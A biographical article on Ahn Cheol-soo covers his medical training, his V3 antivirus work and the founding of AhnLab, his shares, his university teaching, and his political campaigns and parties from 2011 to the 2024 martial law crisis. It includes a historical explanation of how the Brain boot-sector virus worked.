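# Ahn Cheol-soo: physician, AhnLab founder, professor and South Korean lawmaker

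## Medicine, the V3 antivirus program, AhnLab and university teaching, 1980–2012

Ahn Cheol-soo (born 26 February 1962 in Busan) is a South Korean physician, software entrepreneur and politician. As a graduate student in 1988 he wrote the country's first antivirus program, which grew into the product V3, and in 1995 he founded the security company AhnLab. He taught at two leading universities between 2008 and 2012, then turned to politics. He has founded or co-founded several parties and run for president three times, withdrawing in 2012 and 2022 to endorse another candidate and finishing third in 2017 with 21.4 percent of the vote. Since June 2022 he has represented Bundang-gap, a district in the city of Seongnam south of Seoul, in South Korea's single-chamber, 300-member National Assembly. He belongs to the conservative People Power Party (PPP).

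Two blocs dominate South Korean politics: a liberal one, whose main party is now the Democratic Party of Korea, and a conservative one, whose main party is now the People Power Party (PPP). The parties often change their names, but the blocs are much more stable. Voters elect the president directly for a single five-year term. There is only one round, so a candidate can win with well under half the vote, and allies who run against each other risk splitting their supporters. If a conservative gets 40 percent and two liberals get 35 and 25, the conservative wins, although 60 percent of voters chose a liberal. To avoid this, Korean politicians use candidate unification, in which one ally withdraws and backs the other after a private deal or sometimes an opinion poll. A candidate from outside both blocs, as Ahn was for much of his political career, can expect calls to unify in every race.

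### Medical training

Ahn began studying at Seoul National University (SNU), the most prestigious in the country, in 1980. According to AhnLab's published career list for its founder, he received his medical degree in February 1986, a master's in physiology in February 1988 and a doctorate in physiology in February 1991. His dissertation was on cardiac electrophysiology, the study of the heart's electrical signals, according to Moussalli's *Ahn Cheol-soo*, a profile for a business reference work.

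He earned his living in medical schools while he studied. He was an assistant at SNU's College of Medicine from 1986 to 1989, then a full-time lecturer at Dankook University, with a short research visit to Kyushu University in Japan in January 1990. That March, just after turning 28, he became a department head in Dankook's medical college. He was mostly a laboratory scientist and teacher until he began treating patients during his military service as a navy doctor, from February 1991 to April 1994. He did all of his early antivirus work at night while holding these jobs.

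### Brain, Vaccine and V3

Brain, the virus that got Ahn started on antivirus work, infected his computer in 1988, according to Park (2017) in *‘South Korea’s Bill Gates’ seeks to break political mould*. It came from Pakistan and carried a copyright date of 1986. Slade, in *Chapter 7 (c) Brain*, calls it probably the earliest virus for MS-DOS, the operating system of most personal computers at the time.

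Brain is a boot-sector virus. A floppy disk stores data in small numbered blocks called sectors, and a computer that starts from the disk reads the first one, the boot sector, and runs whatever program it finds there. It has no way to tell whether that program is the right one. Highland (1997), in *A History Of Computer Viruses*, took the virus apart with the programmer Bill Kenny, and their analysis gives roughly this sequence:

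1. Brain looks for three free clusters in a row on the disk (a cluster is the smallest unit of space that the system hands out, here two sectors). It marks them as "bad" in the disk's allocation table, so that other programs leave them alone.
2. It copies the original boot sector into the first of these six sectors and puts most of its own code into the others.
3. It writes the opening part of its code over the boot sector, together with the location of the hidden sectors.
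4. When someone next starts a computer from the disk, the machine runs Brain first. Brain loads the rest of itself into the top 7 kilobytes of memory and takes over the routine through which programs read disks. Only then does it run the original boot sector, and the computer starts as usual.
5. From then on Brain checks the floppy disks that the user reads. If a disk lacks Brain's own mark, the hexadecimal number 1234 near the start of the boot sector, Brain infects it.

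The takeover in step 4 also conceals the infection, because a user who inspects the boot sector while Brain is in memory sees the saved original. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, calls Brain the first "stealth" virus for this reason, although Brain also renamed the disk "(c) Brain", which could reveal the infection. The virus did fairly little damage, but on a disk with only one free cluster, it would also overwrite the next two, whatever they held.

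A Brain infection can be cured because the virus keeps the boot sector it displaces. A repair program has to run when the virus is not active in memory, or bypass the hijacked disk routine, because otherwise the virus will redirect the program's read to the saved original. The program can then check the boot sector for the virus's mark, find the hidden sectors, copy the original boot sector back to its place and release the space marked as bad. Ahn's cure must have done some version of this. Repair is much fiddlier when a virus keeps no copy. For one such virus, F-Secure tells users to correct the boot record by hand with a disk editor.

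Repairing the boot sector does not restore files that Brain has overwritten. Kenny also warned that anyone could easily change the 1234 mark, so a program that searched only for that number would miss altered copies, which were already circulating in 1988. The mark did allow something close to real vaccination, because Brain normally does not infect a healthy disk once the mark has been written onto it, though Highland found that the virus sometimes reinfected disks that already had the mark.

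Ahn called his program Vaccine. He published the treatment for Brain in the magazine *Microsoftware* in July 1988, and from August he ran a "Virus Prevention Center" with the magazine's editors. AhnLab's *An SOS to Founder Ahn* (2025) describes how the center worked. Users mailed infected floppy disks to the magazine. Ahn analysed them, wrote a cure and sent it back on another disk. People also came to the office to copy it. He answered questions by phone and sometimes went to a user's home to look at the machine.

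The Jerusalem virus reached Korea in 1989 and the Michelangelo virus in 1991. Ahn extended his program for each, producing a second version, V2 Plus, and then a third, V3. Michelangelo made V3 widely known, according to AhnLab's *Milestones of IT History*, and later versions kept the name. Koreans still call any antivirus program a "vaccine", a usage that AhnLab's *The Origin of 'Vaccine'* (2025) traces to the name of the 1988 program.

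Ahn charged nothing for the program for seven years. AhnLab says he wanted more people to be able to use it, and there is no reason to doubt that. He would also have had trouble selling it. South Korea passed laws against software piracy only in 1988 and enforced them slowly, Moussalli writes, and many users expected to pay only for hardware. Ahn had a salary from medicine. Free copying also suited the problem, since the viruses spread on disks that people copied and passed around.

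### AhnLab, 1995–2005

Ahn left medicine and founded the company on 15 March 1995 as the Ahn Cheol-soo Computer Virus Research Institute, with two employees. Moussalli puts the starting capital at $64,000, half of it from Hangul & Computer, then the country's largest software developer. Individuals still got V3 for free, while companies paid.

He knew nothing about management and learned it while running the firm. He travelled from Seoul to the University of Pennsylvania once a month for a master's degree in the management of technology, which he finished in 1997, and kept in touch with his staff over the internet. Money was short throughout. According to AhnLab (2025), an insurance salesman signed up all 30 employees in 1997, but Ahn did not take out a policy, because he was not sure he could pay the premiums a year later. AhnLab also reports that the staff did not pose for a group photograph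 until 1999, the first year he felt confident that the company would last into the next.

The best-known episode of these years is an offer from McAfee, the American antivirus company, to buy AhnLab for $10 million. AhnLab says the offer came in 1998 and that Ahn refused it to protect his employees' future and Korea's "cybersecurity sovereignty". The accounts of both the offer and his motives come from Ahn and his company. If the sum is right, he turned down more than 150 times AhnLab's founding capital at a time when he feared the company would close.

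The CIH virus struck on 26 April 1999 and crippled some 300,000 computers in South Korea in a single day. In *A Turning Point in Korea’s Cybersecurity Industry (1999)* (2025), AhnLab recalls that it had warned the press beforehand but few people took notice. Afterwards its phone lines jammed, and staff from corporations, government offices and military units came in person to ask for help. AhnLab set up an emergency response team and ran its first surplus that year. Kim, in *Who is Ahn Cheol-soo*, adds that it was only the second Korean software company to pass 10 billion won in annual sales, also in 1999. It is hard to separate the effect of CIH on these results from that of the general spread of computers and the internet, but businesses whose machines had been wiped had an obvious reason to start paying for antivirus software.

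In 2001 AhnLab listed its shares on KOSDAQ, the Korean stock market for technology companies and younger firms. It opened a Japanese subsidiary in 2002 and a Chinese one in 2003, and by mid-2004 it held nearly two-thirds of the South Korean antivirus market.

Ahn resigned as chief executive on 18 March 2005, at the company's tenth anniversary. In his farewell letter, which AhnLab still publishes, he said his main reason was that he wanted to study again, for about two years, before he was too old. He wrote that he had made the decision early in 2004 and had since left more and more of the operations to the chief operating officer, who now took over. Ahn would stay on as chairman of the board but, "contrary to the norm in Korea", would keep out of direct management.

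Much of the letter is about the purpose of a company. He disagreed with the common view that this purpose is profit, which he wrote is the result of making something that customers value. He had wanted to show that a software business could succeed in Korea, that honest work could pay under the country's existing economic structure, and that public interest and profit could go together. He also wrote that he had asked himself every day whether he was still the right person for the organisation. The letter is a founder's account of himself, written for his own staff, but the handover did take place and he never returned as chief executive.

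The company kept growing without him in charge. Annual revenue passed 100 billion won in 2012, which AhnLab says was a first for a Korean software firm, and 200 billion in 2021. In the first half of 2026, it had sales of 130.4 billion won and an operating profit of 7.3 billion (이데일리, *안랩 2분기 영업이익 54억 원…전년比 56.3%↑*, 2026). Management aims for annual sales of 1 trillion won by 2035, several times the present level (강, *안랩, 'AI 네이티브 보안 플랫폼 기업' 전환…2035년 매출 1조 달성*, 2026).

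### Ahn's shares in AhnLab

Ahn gave up the management of AhnLab but kept his shares, which have been an issue throughout his political career. In 2011, when newspapers began to write about him as a candidate, he owned about 37 percent of the company. He had raised his stake through bonds with warrants that AhnLab issued to him in 1999. These bonds are loans to the company that also give the lender the right to buy new shares at a fixed price. In February 2012 Kang Yong-seok, a member of the National Assembly, filed a lawsuit alleging that Ahn had got the bonds far below their market value. AhnLab answered that the price had been higher than the valuations made at the time and that the shareholders had approved the issue (Kim, 2012, *AhnLab rebuffs claim on stock fraud*).

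By then Ahn had promised, in November 2011, to give away half of his holding. The following February he set out plans for a charitable foundation. Its priorities would be jobs, the education of poor students and communication between generations, according to The Korea Times' *Ahn Cheol-soo unveils blueprint for charity foundation* (2012). He declined to comment on whether the gift was related to political ambitions.

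He seems to have kept the promise. In January 2022, Jang reported in *AhnLab, Korea's Only Integrated Security Company... Strong Potential Even Without Themes* that Ahn held 1.86 million shares, or 18.6 percent, half his earlier stake. The Donggurami Foundation, which he had set up with his own shares, held another million, or 9.99 percent. That accounts for a little over half of the shares he gave up, and the rest were presumably sold for cash. It is less clear how much the gift reduced his control of the company, since Jang combined the two holdings to put his effective ownership at 28.59 percent.

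Korean investors trade in "theme stocks", shares that rise and fall with the fortunes of a politician linked to the company. AhnLab is the obvious one for Ahn. His wealth, presumably mostly in these shares, rose from 70.7 billion won to 135.4 billion in the year to September 2011, the month the idea of Ahn as mayor of Seoul took hold (Kim, 2011, *Political iconoclast Ahn is billionaire*). A rise over a whole year can have other causes, but the evidence from the 2022 campaign is more direct. Jang found that AhnLab's share price swung sharply with Ahn's ratings that January, as he passed 10 percent in the polls. AhnLab traded at 4.31 times its net assets, when one to two times was usual on KOSDAQ. Its sales and profits had grown steadily for years, but not at a pace that explained the swings or the premium.

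In the summer of 2026, Ahn bought 40,000 AhnLab shares for 2.1 billion won. The purchase, made public in early July, was his first on the open market since the company's 2001 listing, according to 조 (2026), in *안철수 의원, 안랩 상장 후 첫 장내매수…21억 사재 투입 4만주 취득*. He bought more shares afterwards. Industry observers quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo Buys KRW 2.6 Billion Worth of AhnLab Shares* speculated that he wanted to secure his control after recent changes to company law. By November he had spent 4.1 billion won and held a little over 17 percent of the company. Despite the purchases, this was a smaller stake than he held in 2022, so he must have sold shares since then or the company must have issued new ones.

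He had paid between 50,000 and 60,000 won a share, and 이데일리's *주가 바닥에 베팅한 안철수, 넉달 만에 88억 잭팟* (2026) reported that the price had passed 130,000 won by early November. Politics had little to do with the rise this time. 서울신문's *주가 바닥에 41억 베팅한 안철수…8일만에 75%↑, 오늘도 18%↑* (2026) attributed the rise, 75 percent in eight trading days, to a run of hacking incidents in Korea and abroad and to AhnLab's better earnings.

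### Professor, lecturer and author

After stepping down in 2005, Ahn returned to studying, and in May 2008 he received an MBA in entrepreneurial management from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. That same month he became a chair professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). He taught management there until May 2011, in a graduate school for innovation and technology management, according to a curriculum vitae published by the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea.

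SNU then hired him back, twenty years after his doctorate. From June 2011 to September 2012 he was dean of its interdisciplinary Graduate School of Convergence Science and Technology and also held a professorship in digital contents and information studies. Han (2011) quoted an AhnLab official who thought Ahn had accepted to pass on an entrepreneurial spirit.

Ahn was also an outside director of the steelmaker POSCO from February 2005 to February 2011, and eventually chaired its board. As an outside director, he oversaw the company's managers on behalf of its shareholders but did not run the company himself.

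His lectures did more to make him famous than any of these jobs. From 2009 he toured the country with Park Gyeong-cheol, a well-known economic commentator, holding free public conversations on social affairs called "Youth Concert". Kim reports audiences of more than 1,500 each time, mainly people in their twenties and thirties, and 27 dates for 2011 alone. People came for his advice on life as much as for his opinions.

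Ahn's early books were manuals, such as *Virus Analysis and Vaccine Writing* (1995) and a guide to the Korean edition of Windows 98. He then wrote about himself in *A Strange Computer Doctor*, which covers his seven years of free antivirus work, and *A Fight of a Lifetime*, which runs from the founding of AhnLab to just before its listing. He wrote *The Things We Need Now*, published shortly before he resigned in 2005, for his staff and for younger readers who might avoid some of his mistakes.

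The public viewed him unusually favourably. He came first among trusted leaders in a 2003 Korea Leadership Center survey of 5,169 people. In 2009 job seekers ranked him first among the chief executives they respected, four years after he had stopped being one. Both results come from AhnLab's own list of his honours, which is unlikely to include unfavourable results, but politicians evidently held a similar view. They had already offered him a ministry, a post in the presidential office and the conservative nomination for mayor of Seoul in 2006. He refused them all, saying that he lacked the confidence to survive in politics and that "I don't enjoy exercising power". In September 2012 he left both the deanship and the chairmanship of AhnLab to run for president.

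## Entry into politics and the parties he founded, 2011–2021

### The Seoul mayoral race of 2011

A vacancy in the Seoul mayor's office drew Ahn into politics in 2011. That August the conservative mayor, Oh Se-hoon, staked his job on a referendum over free school lunches, which he wanted to limit to children from poorer families. Turnout was 25.7 percent, too low for a valid result, and he resigned. At one of his Youth Concerts on 2 September, Ahn hinted that he might run for mayor, but he ruled it out four days later.

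In between, Ahn became the clear favourite. A JoongAng Ilbo and Gallup Korea poll of ten possible candidates put him first with 39.5 percent. Park Won-soon, a lawyer who had founded one of the country's largest civic groups, came fifth with 3.0 percent. According to *Game Changer*, an analysis by Woo and Collins for the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, most polls put Ahn above 50 percent, the conservative Na Kyung-won at about 25 percent and Park below 10 percent. The results probably differ because some polls offered voters fewer names.

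Ahn met his old friend Park Won-soon for 50 minutes on 6 September. Park explained why he wanted the job, and Ahn said he would stand aside without conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ahn declines to run, endorses Park*. The newspaper's Korean report called it the first time a front-runner had given way in a candidate unification.

Ahn told reporters that Park would make a better mayor than anyone else. He took his own popularity as a sign that people wanted different leaders, and denied that he was saving himself for a presidential run. Conservatives called his decision not to run a "leftists' political show", The Korea Times (2011) reported in an editorial, though they also seemed relieved to face a weaker opponent. The liberal Democratic Party, which had hoped Ahn would enter its primary, was lukewarm about it.

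Park's support jumped to about 50 percent. He beat the Democratic Party's candidate in an opposition primary on 3 October, then beat Na by 53.3 percent to 46.3 on 26 October. In Woo and Collins's exit poll, 28.2 percent of his voters said they had chosen him because Ahn backed him. These voters cast about 15 percent of all votes, roughly twice the winning margin. They may have misjudged their own reasons, and many would have opposed the conservatives anyway. But it is hard to see how a candidate with 3 percent support could have won even the primary without Ahn.

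Kang (2011) counted Ahn himself among the winners. According to the Asan Institute, he had 48 percent in a late October presidential poll, against 45.9 percent for Park Geun-hye, the leading conservative and daughter of the former military ruler Park Chung-hee.

### The 2012 presidential campaign

In July 2012 Ahn published *Thoughts of Ahn Cheol-soo*, a book of his views written with Jae Jeong-im, a journalism professor. Its subjects include youth unemployment, education, school bullying and North Korea. According to The Korea Times (2012), he had said so little about these before that many analysts took the book as a declaration that he was running for president. One online bookshop sold about 3,200 copies in five hours. Kim (2012), in *'Ahnomics' in the making*, criticized the book for "conventional wisdom and polite evasion on critical subjects".

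He announced his candidacy on 19 September, saying that "old politics should be overhauled", as DW's *A bid for change* (2012) reported. He ran as an independent. That month he visited the graves of three former presidents, two of them admired by conservatives and one by liberals, and said it would be hypocritical to call for unity while treating half the country as enemies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out that he needed a party's help but would look like any other politician if he joined one.

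His political reform plan came out in pieces. In early October he proposed limits on the president's powers, including fewer posts for the president to fill. An editorial in The Korea Times welcomed this as overdue but wanted a clearer vision. The more contentious part followed on 23 October in a lecture at Inha University in Incheon, which DIODEO's *안철수, 정치개혁안 “국회의원ㆍ정당 국고보조금ㆍ중앙당 축소해야···* (2012) summarised:

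- **Fewer lawmakers.** Ahn wanted a smaller National Assembly, with a larger share of its members elected from party lists. Politicians had to give something up themselves, he argued, before they could ask the public to share the burden of narrowing social and economic gaps.
- **Smaller subsidies.** The state was giving the parties about 34.4 billion won. Ahn traced this money to the military regime of Chun Doo-hwan, which he said had introduced it in 1981 to win over the opposition. He thought that parties should live on their members' dues, and that subsidies had made them bloated and bureaucratic.
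- **Weaker central parties.** He wanted to abolish or shrink party headquarters, which he blamed for factional politics, and to let the public choose candidates in open primaries.

Moon Jae-in, the nominee of the main liberal party, by then called the Democratic United Party, objected that cutting back politics was the wrong direction and that parties needed a stronger role. The plan might also have undermined its own aims. A smaller legislature would probably be a weaker check on the president, whose power Ahn also wanted to limit. Electing more members from party lists could strengthen the party headquarters he hoped to abolish, because headquarters usually draw up those lists.

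By then the more urgent question was whether he or Moon would withdraw. The polling company Realmeter surveyed 1,500 adults on 21 and 22 October, with these results in percent:

| Question | Park Geun-hye | Ahn | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three run | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| Park against Ahn | 42.6 | 48.8 | – |
| Park against Moon | 47.2 | – | 45.0 |
| Preferred single opposition candidate | – | 41.7 | 36.9 |

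Ahn and Moon together had the support of half the electorate, but either would have lost a three-way race badly. Friedhoff (2012) had reached the same conclusion in *Ahn Cheol-soo or bust*, using Asan's daily polls, the day after Ahn declared his candidacy. Ahn could argue that he would beat Park Geun-hye. Moon had won the party primary that Ahn bypassed, and his party had failed to get its own candidate onto the ballot in Seoul the year before.

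Ahn and Moon negotiated through much of November but never reached an agreement. During that time, Ahn challenged both rivals to join him in spending only half of the legal campaign limit of 56 billion won. On the evening of 23 November, he withdrew and declared Moon the single candidate. He said that bringing in new politics as president was important but keeping promises to the public mattered most, and he asked people to blame him for the discord. Global Voices, which follows online discussion, found both admiration and regret among Korean internet users.

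Early polls found that only 55 percent of respondents, apparently Ahn's former supporters, would definitely back Moon, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Ahn stayed out of sight for ten days before he asked his supporters to vote for Moon, and a few days later he promised "unconditional" help. One poll at that point had Park Geun-hye ahead by 46.5 percent to 40.5 (Park 2012, *Ahn Cheol-soo pledges full support for opposition candidate Moon Jae-in*). She won on 19 December by 51.6 percent to 48.0, according to Mosler. The gap had narrowed, so Ahn's campaigning may have helped, but it came late. Ahn might have won in Moon's place. The best evidence is his six-point lead over Park Geun-hye in October, but that was in a hypothetical contest two months before the vote.

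### A seat in Nowon and the alliance with the Democrats

In April 2013 Ahn won a by-election in Nowon C, a district in northern Seoul, with 60.5 percent of the vote. It was his first elected office, and he was still an independent. He set up a think tank the next month and began organising a party under the provisional name New Political Vision Party.

In March 2014, before launching his planned party, Ahn merged his group with the Democratic Party to form the New Politics Alliance for Democracy (NPAD), which he led jointly with Kim Han-gil. Local elections were due that June, and two opposition parties would have split the vote again. The merger meant that Ahn, who had presented himself as an alternative to both big parties, now led one of them. In July the NPAD did badly in a round of by-elections and lost a seat in Jeolla, the liberal stronghold in the southwest, to the conservatives for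 the first time in 26 years. Ahn and Kim resigned after only four months as leaders.

Moon later took over the party, and he and Ahn clashed over how to run it. Late in 2015, under pressure over the party's failures, Moon offered to share the leadership with Ahn and Park Won-soon until the general election the next spring. According to vLex's *Ahn Cheol-soo Likely to Oppose 3-way Joint Leadership*, Ahn's aides told a reporter that he did not believe an alliance of three presidential hopefuls would help, and that he might instead propose new recruits and measures against factionalism. In December Ahn demanded a convention to elect a new leader. Moon refused, and Ahn left the party, followed by several other lawmakers, including Kim.

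Ahn's dispute with Moon was about factions, but also about who would lead the party and run for president in 2017. He had already given way to Moon once, and Moon's faction now controlled the party that would choose the next candidate.

### The People Party and the 2016 election

Ahn promised "rational reform" in place of "old progressivism" and "reactionary conservatism", HeraldK's *Ahn promises 'rational reform'* reported. The People Party started in February 2016 with 17 lawmakers, most of whom had been elected for other parties. A twentieth joined in March, giving the party enough members to take part in negotiations over the Assembly's business and to receive more of the public subsidies that Ahn had criticised in 2012.

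Unification came up again before the April election, when the Democrats proposed an alliance. Kim and Chun Jung-bae, Ahn's co-leader, were in favour. Ahn refused, and Kim pulled out of the election in protest.

This time refusing worked. The party had aimed for 20 seats and won 38, enough to hold the balance of power between the two big parties. It came second in the nationwide party-list vote with 26.7 percent. It also won 25 of the 253 districts, but 23 of them were in Jeolla. Ahn's own seat in Nowon, which he held with 52.3 percent, was one of the other two. So he had broad support for a centrist party across the country, but nearly all of his district lawmakers depended on liberal voters in one region.

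In June the election authorities accused three party members, two of them lawmakers, of taking kickbacks from the party's publicity agencies. The party denied receiving any of the money. Ahn and Chun resigned as leaders at the end of the month, less than five months after the party's launch.

### The 2017 presidential election

Ahn still looked like the party's natural candidate for president. The Korea Post's *Presidential candidate of the liberal People's Party* reported that, in a speech to the National Assembly as the party's representative, he set out policies for five "cliffs" facing the country, including weak exports and youth unemployment, and called for a run-off vote in presidential elections. In a run-off system, the two leading candidates face each other in a second round, so allies can run separately in the first without handing victory to their opponent. The reform would have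 removed much of the pressure that had pushed him out of the 2012 race.

The election came early, in May 2017, after the Constitutional Court removed Park Geun-hye from office over a corruption scandal. Ahn won his party's nomination against Sohn Hak-kyu and Park Joo-sun. Conservative voters had no strong candidate of their own, and many found a businessman easier to accept than Moon. Ahn rose quickly in the polls and briefly passed Moon in April.

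To win, Ahn needed both liberals in Jeolla and conservatives in the rest of the country. THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles as they descend, made this hard. The government had agreed to host a battery to defend against North Korean attack, and Ahn had been one of the first politicians to oppose the deployment. As a candidate he accepted it, arguing that it would be "irresponsible" for a new president to reverse an agreement with the United States. The two positions are compatible, since someone can dislike an agreement and still think the country has to honour it. The change also suited the voters he was courting by moving him closer to the conservatives on the campaign's main security question.

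He then did poorly in the television debates. Park wrote just before the vote that Ahn's support had eroded because he lacked the common touch and spoke like an academic. The lectures that made him famous had been friendly conversations in front of admirers, which did little to prepare him for rivals trying to catch him out. He finished third with just under 7 million votes. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2017), a German foundation, gives the shares as 41.1 percent for Moon, 24.0 for the conservative Hong Jun-pyo and 21.4 for Ahn. Hong and Ahn together had more votes than Moon, but a joint candidate might still have lost, because many of Ahn's liberal voters in Jeolla would presumably have chosen Moon over a conservative.

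Within weeks of the election, it emerged that People Party members had fabricated evidence for the party's campaign claim that Moon's son got special treatment when a public agency hired him. The party's own investigators questioned Ahn, but prosecutors did not charge him. In July he apologised and said he would step back from politics to reflect. He ran for the party chairmanship the next month and won it on 27 August.

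### The Bareunmirae Party and the 2018 mayoral race

In his second term as leader, Ahn looked for a partner on the right. The Bareun Party, led by Yoo Seong-min, was made up of conservatives who had broken with Park Geun-hye. In January 2018, Ahn and Yoo announced a merger that neither party had yet formally approved. They hoped to have a larger centrist force ready for the June local elections.

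Ahn lost much of what he had won in 2016 because of the merger. Lawmakers from Jeolla did not want to join forces with conservatives, and 16 members of the People Party set up their own party. The rest joined Yoo's group in the Bareunmirae Party on 13 February. Ahn took no leadership post but headed the new party's recruitment of candidates, and in April he announced his run for mayor of Seoul.

He came third again, with 19.6 percent. The winner was Park Won-soon, for whom he had stood aside seven years earlier. Park was now an established mayor and the candidate of a popular president's party. Ahn had spent much of those seven years fighting former allies.

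In September 2018 he went abroad. He spent a little over a year as a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, then a few months at Stanford Law School, according to the curriculum vitae published by AMCHAM Korea. He later said the political systems he had observed in Europe influenced his ideas on reform at home.

### The second People Party and the charge of "party-founding addiction"

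When Ahn returned in January 2020, the Bareunmirae Party was breaking up. Yoo and seven other lawmakers had left that month. Ahn fell out with the chairman, Sohn, who had run against him for the 2017 nomination, and left the party on 29 January. On 23 February he registered a new party, again called the People Party.

Many people had lost patience by then. Ahn had already co-founded or co-led three parties, and Yi (2020) asked whether "the fourth time" would be a charm. According to Lim's *Park Joo-sun*, Park, who was still in the Bareunmirae Party, spoke of people with a "new party founding addiction" and said that a dispute over who should lead did not justify another party. Park was not a neutral judge, since he had lost the 2017 nomination to Ahn, but the record supported him. Ahn had spent about two years or less in each of his first three parties, and two of his departures followed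 a fight with the leader.

Ahn described his career differently in a letter to readers of his new book that January, which Asia Economy's report *Ahn Cheol-soo* quotes. He wrote that he had caught living viruses as a doctor, then computer viruses, and was now after the virus of old politics. Politics, he wrote, had to make sure that honest people who followed the rules could live well. In February, his own allies pressed him to join the main conservative party in an alliance against Moon. He refused, saying that the "practical centrist" path was hard but right for the country, according to Asia Economy's *Ahn Cheol-soo Faction Demands Integration and Alliance with Future United Party*.

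On this view his aim stayed the same and the parties were only means to it. That fits his refusal to ally with the Democrats in 2016 and with the conservatives in February 2020. It also fits an electoral system in which small parties have to merge or risk losing nearly every district. It fits his next step less well. In the April 2020 general election his party ran candidates only on the party list, not in the districts, so as not to split the opposition vote, which in practice helped the conservatives. Lim reported in *Son Hak-kyu* that Sohn asked whether an organisation without district candidates was a party at all, and called it a satellite of the conservative party.

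During the 2020 election campaign, Ahn, who still had his medical licence, treated patients in Daegu in early March, when the city was the centre of the country's first large Covid-19 outbreak. In April he ran about 400 kilometres across the country in 14 days. He did not stand for election himself, and his party won three seats, compared with 38 four years earlier.

### The 2021 mayoral race

Mayor Park Won-soon died in office in July 2020, and that December Ahn announced that he would run for mayor of Seoul again. His main rival for the opposition vote was Oh Se-hoon of the PPP, whose resignation as mayor had led to the 2011 election. The two agreed to use an opinion poll to choose which of them would face the Democratic candidate. Oh won the poll in March 2021, and Ahn withdrew.

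It was his third withdrawal in ten years, but the first that followed a defeat. In 2011 he had given up a commanding lead, and in 2012 he had stepped aside before anything was settled. This time he kept to a result that he and Oh had agreed to accept. Oh took back the mayor's office on 7 April. The Democrats also lost Busan that day, and Lee (2021), in *After an Electoral Loss, Will South Korea’s President Change His Policies?*, called the losses their worst electoral defeat since they came to power in 2017.

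## The 2022 withdrawal and the People Power Party years, 2022–2026

### The 2022 presidential race

After losing the Seoul poll to Oh, Ahn discussed merging his People Party into the PPP, but talks with the PPP's leader, Lee Jun-seok, broke down in August 2021. The two sides disagreed over how to choose a joint presidential candidate, and Ahn wanted the PPP to take the name of his party, which had three seats to the PPP's hundred or so.

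Ahn declared his third run for president on 1 November 2021, and his party nominated him three days later with 92 percent of the vote. The People Power Party chose Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor general new to party politics. The Democratic Party's candidate was Lee Jae-myung, a former governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul.

In February 2022 Ahn offered to let an opinion poll decide between him and Yoon, as he had done with Oh. Yoon did not accept, and a week later Ahn dropped the offer and said he would stay in the race. On 3 March, six days before the election, he withdrew and endorsed Yoon. Koreans living abroad had already voted, so any votes they had cast for him did not count.

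### Did the withdrawal decide the election?

Yoon beat Lee Jae-myung by 48.56 percent to 47.83, a margin of 0.73 points. Ahn had been polling at about 10 percent, well above that margin, but whether his withdrawal made Yoon president depends on how his supporters split.

Suppose all 10 points went to the two leading candidates, with a share *p* going to Yoon. Yoon's net gain over Lee was then 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. The withdrawal was decisive only if this exceeded Yoon's 0.73-point winning margin, so *p* had to be more than about 53.7 percent.

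| Share of Ahn's supporters going to Yoon | Yoon's net gain (points) | Result if Ahn had stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Yoon wins by 0.73 |
| 53.65% | 0.73 | Tie |
| 55% | 1.0 | Lee wins by 0.27 |
| 60% | 2.0 | Lee wins by 1.27 |
| 70% | 4.0 | Lee wins by 3.27 |

Yoon needed a larger share of Ahn's supporters if Ahn had fewer of them. Minor candidates often lose support at the end of a campaign, and if Ahn would have finished with 6 percent of the vote, Yoon needed about 56 percent of his supporters. Some of them presumably stayed at home. In that case, if Ahn would have won 10 percent, Yoon's lead over Lee among all of Ahn's supporters, including those who didn't vote, had to be more than 7.3 percentage points.

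Polls could not settle the matter at the time, because South Korean law bans publishing new ones in the last six days of a campaign, and the ban began the day Ahn withdrew. The closest precedent is 2012, when only 55 percent of people who were apparently his former supporters said they would definitely back Moon. The same share for Yoon would have been just enough, even if everyone else had gone to Lee. But the electorate was different in 2012 and Moon was a liberal, so the precedent shows little more than that Ahn's supporters do not follow him as a bloc.

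Ahn's supporters probably leaned modestly towards Yoon, since Ahn had spent two years opposing the Democratic government. On balance, the withdrawal probably decided the election. The calculation leaves out voters whom the deal annoyed. If the deal drove some supporters of smaller left-wing candidates to Lee, Yoon needed more of Ahn's voters to offset them.

### The transition committee and Bundang-gap

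Yoon appointed Ahn to chair his transition committee, which draws up a new president's programme between the election and the inauguration, but Ahn had less say over appointments. In April one of his closest allies left the committee, and Ahn cancelled a day's engagements after Yoon picked a cabinet that included none of Ahn's allies. He and Yoon made up that evening.

On 18 April Ahn and Lee Jun-seok announced that the People Party would merge into the PPP. The PPP kept its own name, as it had the year before. Ahn became an ordinary member of the main conservative party for the first time, with few lawmakers of his own to give him bargaining power.

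Ahn needed a seat, and on 8 May he declared for the by-election in Bundang-gap, which Kim Eun-hye had given up to run for governor of Gyeonggi. The district was a comfortable choice because it contains Pangyo, a technology hub where AhnLab has its head office. He won on 1 June with 62.5 percent of the vote.

He held the seat in the April 2024 general election with 53.3 percent. His vote count rose from 83,747 to 87,315 because turnout is higher in a general election, but his opponents gained far more votes. The PPP won only 108 of the 300 seats nationwide.

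### The 2023 leadership contest

Ahn ran for leader of the PPP in early 2023. He presented himself as Yoon's partner and spoke of a "Yoon–Ahn alliance", a reasonable description of their relationship the previous spring. The presidential office reacted angrily. A senior aide said publicly that it was wrong for a candidate to treat himself as the president's equal, and the office kept criticizing Ahn through the campaign.

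The party also changed its rules in December 2022, dropping the 30 percent weight it had given to opinion polls of the general public and leaving the choice of leader entirely to its members. This put Ahn at a disadvantage, because he had always done better with the public than with party activists and had been a member for less than a year. Kim Gi-hyeon, whom Yoon's allies backed, won in the first round on 8 March 2023. Ahn came a distant second with 23.4 percent.

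Ahn's withdrawal in 2022 had gained him a committee chair and a safe seat, but not Yoon's lasting support. It is hard to know how much the presidential office contributed to his defeat, since Kim also had much deeper roots in the party.

### The votes on Yoon's impeachment

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted within hours to end it, and he complied. Ahn called on Yoon to resign and said he would vote for impeachment if Yoon did not, whatever his party decided.

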